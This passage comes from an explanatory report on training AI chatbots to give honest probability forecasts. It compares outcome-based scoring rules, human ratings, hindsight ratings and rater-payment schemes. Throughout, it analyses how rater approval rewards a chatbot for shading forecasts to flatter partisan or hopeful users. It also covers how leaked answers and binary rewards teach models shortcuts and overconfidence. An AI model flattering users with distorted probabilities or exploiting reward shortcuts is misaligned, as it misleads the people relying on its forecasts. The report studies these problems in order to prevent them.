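More generally, if the true chance is *p* and one forecaster exaggerates it by *d*, the number of questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², so halving the exaggeration quadruples that number.

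| Exaggeration of a 60% chance | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 96 |
| 10 points | 384 |
| 5 points | 1,536 |

A chatbot could therefore shade its forecasts by 5 points throughout a US midterm election without anyone being able to show it from the results. The two-supporter test would reveal the shading much faster. Training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 questions are big enough to correct errors of this size, but only if most of the questions are independent. Ye and colleagues' training events yielded 3,965 forecasts, but forecasts of the same event on different dates all depend on one outcome.

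A developer could reduce the noise by rewarding forecasts for being close to a market price instead. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. For political questions, using market prices could bring back the original problem, because bettors' hopes may also influence prices. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes what happened.

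### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. The strongest evidence comes from Metaculus, which runs tournaments on questions that are still open, so nobody can look up the answers. It compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A negative score means the professionals won.

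| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Even the spring gap had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, across 99 questions, according to Metaculus. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individual humans still have a slight edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

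The other main comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledged that its method for extending the comparison to later questions grows less reliable over time.

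Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, and that the AI systems might be copying the market prices they could see. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the point about copying has some support. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of ForecastBench's forecasters did worse than the market price they were given and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest, so on this measure the humans didn't show independent skill either.

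*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concluded that no claim of parity with superforecasters had yet faced a test rigorous enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise. The summer Metaculus result is newer than most of this debate and doesn't raise the same worry about leaks. De Neufville (2026), a former skeptic who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

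These results don't show that outcome-based training is responsible. In March 2026, Mantic wrote that the most successful tournament entries had combined a general-purpose model with a good system for gathering news, and that, as far as it knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. The results also don't measure flattery, because a tournament bot has no user to please. The same underlying model could forecast well in a tournament and still tell a nervous supporter of A what they hoped to hear.

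### Asking people to rate the forecast afterwards

A developer who wants to keep human ratings could collect them once the outcome is known. People may judge a forecast poorly before an election but much better once they know the result.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with shopping advice. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. If the chatbot says they all do, the customer will be pleased at first but may later receive a television without it. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown what happened next, a method they call *hindsight simulation*. Language models played the customers and supplied the ratings during training.

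Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

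Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, even when politics isn't involved.

Hindsight simulation is harder to apply to forecasts. The chatbot could have reported whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody knows who will win next month's election, so a simulation would have to invent the result. If it made candidate A win half the time when A's real chance was 35%, raters would learn to trust forecasts that were too hopeful about A. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for creating false hopes. That should hold for elections too, so hindsight simulation might remove the reward for flattery but leave the simulator's own mistakes in place.

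Waiting for the real result avoids invented outcomes but exposes feedback to *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Everyone read the same facts except for two details: whether the patient or his doctor decided to go ahead, and whether the operation succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

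| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision was equally sensible in every case. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings when the operation failed. The effect among them was fairly large, at 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise.

People will probably treat forecasts the same way. If a chatbot gives A a 35% chance and A wins, many users will blame the forecast, even if 35% was right. In the simulated elections described earlier, participants lost trust in forecasts that had favored the loser, largely because of bad luck.

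The Brier score also penalizes unlucky forecasts, but its penalties are sized so that an honest estimate scores best in the long run. People's blame may not work this way. Suppose users give a thumbs up whenever a forecast favored the eventual winner. If A has a 35% chance of winning, forecasts of 35% and 1% will both earn a thumbs up in 65% of such races. A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn which side to favor but have no reason to get the probability right.

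If the outcome is known and the forecast is a number, calculating the score is better than asking people for their opinion. Their later ratings would be more useful for things the score leaves out, such as whether the explanation helped them decide what to do.

### Charged questions that are hard to score

Outcome-based rewards work best on questions with a clear answer that arrives soon. Many of the forecasts people care about most aren't like that.

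Even clear questions can reveal their answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system selected contained the answer in their text. When the researchers trained a model on questions without fixing this, its forecasts got worse. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 conference version of the work, explains that such flaws teach the model shortcuts. Search engines can also reveal answers, because publishers update old articles without changing the date.

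Resolved questions can also leak the outcome in a subtler way. Suppose a developer gathers resolved questions in March, and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question can have resolved by March only if the minister has already resigned. A model trained on many such questions would learn that ministers always resign. To keep this leak out of their test questions, Turtel and colleagues (2025) used only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

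Official figures may be disputed. If a government reports inflation of 5% and independent economists estimate 10%, the answer to whether inflation exceeded 7% depends on the source. The usual solution is to name the source in the question. But if that source is the statistics office, the model learns to predict what the office will publish, while someone who asks a chatbot whether food will become unaffordable wants to know about the prices they will pay.

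Developers can also drop questions that nobody can settle. The 2026 *Future-as-Label* experiment discarded any event whose outcome its resolver couldn't determine with high confidence. This helps keep the data clean, but it probably removes the most bitterly contested events, so a chatbot's forecasts about those would go uncorrected. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents AI forecasts alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, at least labels which questions resolved and which Metaculus annulled.

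A partisan choice of questions can bias a model even if every outcome is recorded correctly. If a newspaper covers outsiders from party A only when they are about to pull off an upset, the outsiders in questions written from its articles will usually win. A model trained on those questions would get a higher reward by raising its forecasts for the party in every race, and would then overestimate the party's chances in races the newspaper ignored.

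Models can score better by using such patterns. In the tournament before the one Mantic used for its test, only 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved as yes. A forecaster who knew nothing else and always answered 18.8% would have scored 22.3 in the test, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. One safeguard is to test on questions from sources not used in training. Chandak and colleagues trained on articles from outlets such as CNN and Forbes, tested on others including Fox News and Al Jazeera, and still found a large improvement.

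Forecasts can also change the outcome. If a widely used chatbot gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and the chance may really be 10%. If it says 95%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make the chance 95%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, so the reward favors the forecast that starts a bank run. A gloomy election forecast might also discourage a candidate's donors.

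A model's forecasts can affect the outcomes it is trained on if the questions are still open and people can see the forecasts. Training on past events avoids this problem because the model's predictions can't change them. Xu et al. describe a system called FutureWorld that trains on open questions and gives the reward once they resolve. Training this way isn't a problem for a research model whose forecasts nobody reads, but it could be for a chatbot with millions of users.

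Some questions never resolve. Before Argentina's 2023 election, Marino Fages asked people to predict the economy under each of three candidates. Only one could win, so two-thirds of the forecasts could never be scored. These conditional forecasts are also where partisans differed, and where a chatbot could flatter them with the least risk of being proved wrong. It could tell a candidate's opponents that unemployment will soar if the candidate wins, and if the candidate loses, the forecast can't be checked. Over many elections, a developer can score the forecasts whose condition came true, but the economies under the winners may differ from those the losers would have had.

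When a patient asks about their own chances and an AI estimates a 20% chance of survival, the outcome can't show whether 20% was the right number for them, because they either survive or they don't. At best, a developer can check whether about a fifth of the patients given that estimate survived.

A more practical difficulty is the wait for outcomes. A developer can train a model on last June's election because the election took place after the model's training text ended and the result is already known. A question about whether someone will survive for five years can take five years to resolve, and by then the model will be long out of date. Hospitals have older records, which a model is unlikely to have seen if they are confidential. With the patients' permission or suitable privacy protection, a developer could hide the outcomes from the model and train it to predict them. But those patients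 had the treatments available five or more years ago, so the model's predictions might be too pessimistic for someone starting a newer treatment today.

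## Scoring rules that make the honest probability the best answer

A developer who rewards forecasts after the outcome still has to choose a formula for the reward. Some formulas that look fair reward exaggeration, and others don't penalize it. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse expected score. Only a strictly proper rule gives a chatbot a reason to state the probability it believes instead of one that flatters its users.

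### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a chatbot's best estimate of candidate A's chances is *q*, but it states the probability *p*. If A wins, which the chatbot expects with probability *q*, the Brier score is (1 − *p*)². If A loses, it is *p*². The expected score is therefore:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The chatbot can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the race. It can change (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if it states its real estimate and positive otherwise, so no other answer is as good as the honest one.

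The same formula shows how much exaggeration worsens the expected score. Stating 55% when the estimate is 35% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the score. Stating 40% adds only 0.0025, so small exaggerations carry almost no penalty.

The *logarithmic score* uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes a confident miss much more severely. The table shows both scores as penalties for a forecast that A will win when A loses.

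| Stated chance for A | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99.9% instead of 90% triples the logarithmic penalty but raises the Brier score by less than a quarter. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. One such penalty would ruin a training run, so developers who use the logarithmic score have to cap it.

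In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with five strictly proper scoring rules, using 7,076 resolved questions about news events. On 965 other questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, while the copies trained with the Brier and logarithmic scores both had 0.165. Training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 11.0 points to 5.7 with the Brier score and 4.3 with the logarithmic score.

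The least successful of the five rules gave most of its weight to errors near 50% and reduced the calibration gap only to 9.5 points. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between rules may be due to chance.

### Rewards that make exaggeration free or profitable

A developer might simply reward a forecast for landing on the right side of 50%. This rule rewards an honest 35% and a reckless 1% equally, as do users who give a thumbs up whenever a forecast favored the winner. Gneiting and Raftery call it the *zero-one score* and class it as proper but not strictly proper, because other answers can tie with the honest one but never beat it. If the chatbot also gets even a tiny bonus for pleasing A's supporters, its best answer rises from 35% to just under 50%.

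Another simple reward gives the chatbot *p* if A wins and 1 − *p* if A loses. It isn't proper. If A's chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is highest when the chatbot claims to be certain A will win.

A model can also become overconfident when it is rewarded for correct answers regardless of its stated confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained a small model this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and it became too confident even in its wrong answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that such a reward doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess.

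In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani et al. keep the reward for a correct answer but subtract a Brier penalty on the model's confidence. If a model's pick for the winner of an election has a probability *c* of being right, and the model honestly reports *c* as its confidence, its expected reward is *c* − *c*(1 − *c*), or *c*². The model therefore does best to name the most likely winner and report its confidence honestly. They found that this reward substantially improved calibration without making answers less accurate.

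*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score can fail in this combination. A model that is 50% sure of its answer and says so would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get zero by naming somebody who can't win and reporting 0% confidence.

### Adding a reward for pleasing the rater

Rewarding correct answers and calibration together can work because both depend on what happened. A rating that favors welcome forecasts doesn't. Suppose a chatbot answering A's supporters gets this reward, where *y* is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses:

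−(*p* − *y*)² + *bp*

The number *b* measures how much raters prefer higher forecasts for A, multiplied by the weight the developer gives to ratings. If the chatbot's real estimate is *q*, its expected reward is:

−(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*) + *bp*

As *p* rises, this changes at the rate −2(*p* − *q*) + *b*. Setting the rate to zero gives the best answer:

*p* = *q* + *b*/2

If the chatbot's estimate is 40% and *b* = 0.2, it gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. Adding 10 percentage points lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 from the rating.

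Even a slight bias among raters can produce a value of 0.2. In the earlier example, raters who preferred a 55% forecast to a 35% one in 55% of comparisons created a reward gap of 0.20. If the reward rises linearly with the forecast, that is 0.01 per percentage point, or 1 over the whole range. A developer who added this rating to the Brier reward at a fifth of its full weight would get *b* = 0.2.

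Any positive *b* will distort the forecast, because a small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy. Halving the weight on ratings halves the distortion but doesn't remove it. If B's supporters have the same bias in the other direction, the chatbot will tell them that B has a 70% chance. It would then fail the two-supporter test, because it told A's supporters that A has a 50% chance, and the two figures add up to 120%.

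The choice of scoring rule matters more when the honest probability is very low. With the logarithmic score, a bonus of *b* = 0.4 also turns 40% into 50%, but it turns 5% into only 8%. The Brier score with *b* = 0.2 turns 5% into 15%. The logarithmic score would therefore limit false hope better for patients with little chance of recovery.

A safer approach is to reward the probability and the wording separately. The distortion arises only because the rating depends on *p*. Gneiting and Raftery note that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when a quantity that doesn't depend on the forecast is added to it. A developer could score the probability against the outcome and ask people to rate only the wording, with the number held fixed. Patients choosing between the earlier blunt and kind answers couldn't favor a higher number, because both answers give 20%.

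Raters might still prefer wording that plays the number down, such as "these figures are often wrong". The developer could check for this by asking readers what chance of survival they took away from each answer. If the kind answer left them thinking 40%, it would have misled them despite stating 20%.

### When a proper score makes calibration worse

The proof that the Brier score is proper concerns the average over all possible outcomes, but training uses single outcomes. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that this difference can matter a great deal. They trained a model to estimate, at each play of an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. When they rewarded it with the Brier score for the game's final result, its calibration got worse.

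Part of the problem was noise. Each result pulled the model toward whatever had just happened, and a real training run may not include enough games for these pulls to average out.

The reward also made the model's arguments incoherent. The model wrote an argument before giving its probability, and training to optimize the probability changed the argument too.

Singh and colleagues dealt with the noise by replacing the result of each game with the win rate of past teams in the same situation. If 70% of those teams won, a forecast of 70% earns the best reward however this game ends. They either had the model give only a number or protected its reasoning with a *gradient mask*, which stops training from adjusting the reasoning text directly. With these changes, a model with 7 billion parameters that gave only a number became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than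 a leading general-purpose model that had no special training.

That success was limited. The trained model had the same Brier score as the general-purpose model and a simple statistical table, and the market was slightly more accurate than all three. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's advantage to live information about the game. A reward based on past win rates can discourage a model from using such information. If the quarterback has just been injured, a model that sensibly lowers its forecast moves away from the historical rate and loses reward.

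Elections offer far fewer past cases than football. A developer could use how often candidates who were three points behind a month before the vote went on to win, but somebody would have to decide which races were similar enough, and a partisan could bias that choice. For an unprecedented event, such as the collapse of a particular treaty, there may be no useful rate.

Training on single outcomes doesn't always harm calibration. All five rules that Turtel and colleagues tested improved it, even though their model also reasoned before answering. Thinking Machines' published training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, also uses the Brier score on prediction-market questions. It improved one model's score on later questions from 0.200 to 0.171, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score slipped back to 0.193 three-quarters of the way through training.

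The training algorithm may explain some of the difference between such results. Many algorithms divide the rewards for a group of answers by how much those rewards vary. If the group has only two forecasts, this reduces every comparison to a plain win or loss, which can favor exaggeration, as in the earlier comparison of 60% and 80% forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues left out this step to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because it gives up accuracy to keep the trained model similar to the original. If the starting model already flatters its users, the penalty would help preserve that tendency.

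### Paying raters for their own forecasts

Developers can apply the same scoring rules to raters. A developer could ask people for their own probability instead of whether they like a chatbot's forecast, then pay them after the vote according to their Brier score. If the payment is $10 × (1 − Brier score), a supporter who privately gives A a 35% chance but reports 55% will earn 40 cents less on average than if they had reported 35%.

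Such a scoring rule discourages people from giving answers they don't believe, but it doesn't correct a sincere belief. A supporter whose hopes have led them to believe the chance is 55% will still report 55%. Most of the partisan gap remained when Argentine forecasters could earn prizes for accuracy. Paying for accuracy at least gives people a reason to look at the polls before answering.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that proper scoring guarantees honesty only from people who care about their average payment and not about risk. A cautious rater might report something closer to 50% to make the payment more predictable, since a report of exactly 50% earns $7.50 whoever wins.

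The developer doesn't have to score every answer. Honest reporting is still best if each answer has some fixed chance of being scored, such as one in ten, and that chance doesn't depend on the outcome.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a reasonable-looking payment rule can stop the honest probability from being the best answer. The rule multiplies a person's Brier score by the fraction of the time the question was open that they took part. If a 100-day question resolves after 10 days, someone who forecast for those 10 days gets full weight instead of a tenth.

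Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign within 100 days. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance the minister will resign in the first 10 days and no chance afterward, and plans to forecast only during those 10 days. Their error will count fully if the minister resigns and only a tenth as much if not. The best report is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10%.

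Paying only for questions that resolve early would create an even stronger incentive. As with training questions gathered too soon, the resignation questions that resolved early would all resolve as yes, so raters would do best to answer 100%.

### Paying raters to choose the more accurate forecast

The developer could instead keep the usual choice between two AI answers and ask raters which will get the better Brier score. This would fit easily into existing methods for collecting preference data, but the payment needs care. Suppose one answer gives A a 35% chance of winning and the other gives 55%. The 35% forecast will score better if A loses and the 55% forecast if A wins, so a fixed prize for choosing the better-scoring answer would in effect pay raters to predict whether A will win. A rater who believes A's chance is 48% would therefore pick 35%, even though 55% is closer to their belief.

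Paying the rater according to the score of the chosen forecast solves this. The rater expects a Brier score of about 0.267 from the 35% answer and 0.255 from the 55% answer, and picks 55% because lower scores are better. Anyone who puts A's chance above 45%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, should do the same. A supporter who believes 35% but enjoys reading 55% now expects to earn less by choosing it.

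### Questions that resolve late or never

Forecasts about how the economy would do under a losing candidate never resolve, so people can't be paid for their accuracy. Five-year survival forecasts may resolve too late for payment to be a useful incentive. Several methods therefore score people by comparing their answers with each other's. Lehmann advises against these methods whenever the outcome is available, because comparing answers directly with the truth is better.

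Paying raters simply to agree with each other would encourage them to guess the majority view. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose *peer prediction* to avoid this. Their example is about product reviews, but its numbers apply equally well to judging forecasts. Suppose half of a chatbot's long-range forecasts are sound. Raters call a sound forecast good 85% of the time and an unsound one good 45% of the time.

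A rater who thinks a forecast is bad should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will call it good, so a reward for agreement would make this rater say "good". Under peer prediction, the rater still says only "good" or "bad", but the developer turns the answer into a probability that the next rater will say "good", which is 71% after "good" and 54% after "bad". The payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the next rater's actual answer. All the payoffs are negative, so closer to zero is better, and the developer can add a constant to make them positive.

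| Rater's report | Payoff if the next rater says "good" | Payoff if the next rater says "bad" | Expected payoff for a rater who thinks it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" (dishonest) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

A rater scores better by being honest, but only if the next rater is also honest. If everyone says "good" regardless, each rater gets −0.34, which is better than honest raters can expect. A rater who says "bad" instead gets −0.62. Supporters of A who all call hopeful forecasts good would therefore score higher than an honest group, and none of them would gain by being the only one to stop.

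This happened in an experiment Lehmann describes, where people played a simple peer-prediction game many times and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful. But the game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, so peer prediction might compare better on harder tasks.

Peer prediction also requires the developer to know what raters believed beforehand, and it assumes that they all started with the same beliefs, but supporters of rival candidates usually start with different ones.

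The developer does not need to know these beliefs to use the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Raters give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than raters predicted.

Suppose 40% of raters say that unemployment would have passed 10% under the losing candidate, while the typical prediction was that 25% would say so. Their answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the majority answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, so the method can reward an honest minority. It works because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect it to turn out more common than the typical prediction.

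*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward for language models and notes that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero in two situations. One is when the public already knows how opinion divides, which polling makes common in politics. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons. Raters can also coordinate on false answers, as they can with peer prediction.

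Most experiments with the truth serum don't really test how it works. According to Lehmann, researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn them more. This makes answers more truthful, but the same statement might work with any scoring system that people trusted. In one experiment without such a statement, people reported which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. As they saw their scores, they claimed to recognize fewer invented names, which is better evidence for the method itself.

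### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing good forecasters into separate groups and asking each person to predict another group's median forecast. The closer the prediction is to that median, the more the person earns. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully and be accurate, each person's best prediction of its median is usually their own best estimate of the truth.

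They tested the idea on 1,284 people, who predicted things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to what happened, and another for being close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery.

On the main measure, scoring people against the superforecasters worked about as well as scoring them against reality. The median errors were 0.18 and 0.19 standard deviations below the lottery group's. On a measure that covered people's whole range of predictions, scoring against reality worked slightly better.

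This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of people much more skilled than themselves. They had good reason to treat the superforecasters' median as a stand-in for the truth. The result may not hold when ordinary raters predict each other's answers.

Karger and colleagues also used the method on a question nobody could settle directly. In 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams' estimates were fairly similar, but agreement alone doesn't show that they were right.

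The researchers illustrate the danger with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they expect a particular answer from each other, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if they know that one of them will always do the careful work, and that careful work leads to one answer, only that answer is stable.

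Careful work doesn't solve the problem if the people doing it share a bias. Suppose a supporter of A thinks the chance that A's tax plan would have prevented a recession is 35%, but expects other supporters to say 55%. If those supporters are the reference group, reporting 35% brings a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, and reporting 55% brings none. Splitting A's supporters into two random groups wouldn't help, because both groups would have the same bias.

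Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters may adjust their answers to match biased peers, and recommend using people with strong records of accuracy. Those records have to come from questions that have resolved. Someone can have an excellent record on election results and still share their party's assumptions about tax policy, which election results rarely test.

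## Choosing, balancing and correcting raters

Some forecasts resolve too late to supply a reward, and an outcome can't show whether an explanation was useful. Developers will probably keep using human ratings in both cases, but they can change whose ratings count and how much. They could select raters who have forecast well in the past, give each political camp equal weight, or estimate each rater's bias and subtract it.

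### Choosing raters by their record

People who forecast well one year usually forecast well the next. Karvetski and colleagues examined 990 cases in which someone took part in two consecutive seasons of the IARPA tournament. Accuracy in the first season predicted accuracy in the second better than any other indicator they tried, with a correlation of about .70.

With a correlation of .70 between seasons, people who are one standard deviation more accurate than average in one season will be about 0.7 standard deviations more accurate in the next. A developer who kept only the top tenth, who are about 1.75 standard deviations above average, could expect them to be about 1.2 above average the following season. However, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy score by the share of questions they had answered, so part of the correlation may reflect steady participation. A good record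 is also only weakly correlated with the accuracy of any one forecast (.13).

Karvetski and colleagues also took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty from the highest-ranked people. Ranking people by past accuracy was one of the best ways to improve the combined forecast, especially when it was a mean. The median was harder to improve on because it already limits the influence of extreme forecasts.

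But a developer who wants ratings needs people who can judge someone else's forecast. The tournament's raters were forecasters themselves, yet their ratings were only weakly related to the accuracy of the forecasts they rated, so forecasting experience isn't enough. No published analysis seems to have checked whether the most accurate forecasters among them also gave the best ratings.

There is some reason to expect they would. Suppose candidate A has a 35% chance of winning, and raters choose between forecasts of 35% and 55% by picking the one closer to their own estimate. They will choose correctly whenever their estimate is below 45%. In the table, each group's estimates are assumed to follow a bell curve.

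| Group's average estimate | Standard deviation | Share who choose the 35% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20 points | 69% |
| 35% | 5 points | 98% |
| 43% | 5 points | 66% |

The first two groups have no political bias and differ only in skill. For the skilled group, preferring forecasts that match its expectations is almost the same as preferring accurate ones. The third group is just as consistent, but its members' hopes raise their estimate of A's chances by 8 points, and they make slightly worse choices than the unskilled group. A good record of forecasting oil prices would not reveal this bias, so developers should test raters on questions as politically charged as the forecasts they will judge.

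### Whether skilled reasoners are less biased

Some psychologists have argued that skilled reasoners are more politically biased than other people because they are better at defending what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Kahan and colleagues in which people interpreted a small table of numbers.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task, using invented data. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the data favor gun control. A common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

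Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers interpreted data tables more accurately, except when the correct answer went against their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most politically divided in their answers.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But being good with numbers helped just as much when the answer didn't suit them as when it did. The paper cites ten earlier attempts by other researchers, of which one replicated the original finding, six failed to and three had mixed results.

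*Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly reports that more numerate people were less biased in absolute terms, but that numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes were related to the direction of their bias.

Skilled reasoners therefore don't seem to be more biased, but they aren't neutral. A numeracy test should give a developer more accurate raters without removing their political lean. Stagnaro and colleagues also found that hopes and expectations might both contribute to the bias. After they controlled for people's prior beliefs about the policy, political identity still made a difference of 8 points, and agreement with those beliefs made a separate difference of 6 points.

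The evidence on open-mindedness is less direct. In the tournament, people who revised their forecasts in small steps tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .57). Small revisions suggest a willingness to keep adjusting, but a person can adjust often and still discount bad news about their own party.

A developer could also try to measure raters' political bias directly. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, 2026) developed a test of twenty true-or-false claims about climate and energy, and migration and security. The correct answer suits the left for ten claims and the right for the other ten. Someone who answers six from each group correctly shows no bias, while someone who answers four from the first group and eight from the second correctly is equally accurate overall but biased to the right.

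Among 446 Germans, bias correlated only weakly with political knowledge (−.14) and education (−.17). Stolp and colleagues conclude that bias isn't just a lack of knowledge. But their scale runs from left-leaning to right-leaning bias, so the correlations mean that better-informed people scored slightly further left. If knowledge made both sides more biased, the correlation could still be close to zero.

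Bias on one pair of topics correlated with bias on the other at .35. The average person leaned left on climate and right on migration, so a developer who screened raters with climate questions might choose people who judge migration forecasts poorly. The test's reliability was .65 out of 1, so any one person's score contains a lot of error.

### Balancing the panel

A developer could let raters' opposing biases cancel out instead of looking for unbiased raters. Suppose 70% of raters support A and 30% support B, and each rater adds 0.9 points to a forecast that favors their side and 0.5 points to a long answer.

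| Feature of the forecast | Added by A's supporters | Added by B's supporters | Average over all raters | Average with equal weight for each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Favors B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Long answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without weighting, forecasts that favor A get an undeserved advantage of 0.36 points. Giving the two groups of raters equal weight removes this advantage but makes the average slightly less precise. With 100 raters split 70–30, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 84 raters.

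Equal weights fully cancel the bias only if both camps are equally biased. If B's supporters added only 0.5 points for a welcome forecast, A would keep an advantage of 0.20. Weighting also doesn't correct the preference for long answers, because both camps share it. For the same reason, a politically balanced panel would still favor hopeful medical forecasts.

Experiments with news articles suggest that mixed groups can judge political claims well. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles in full, and the average correlation between their ratings was .62.

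When participants could see who had published the articles, the average rating of eight people, balanced between the parties, had a correlation of .58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. With 22 people, the correlation was .66. A balanced crowd of 26 would rate a true article above one that wasn't true 86% of the time.

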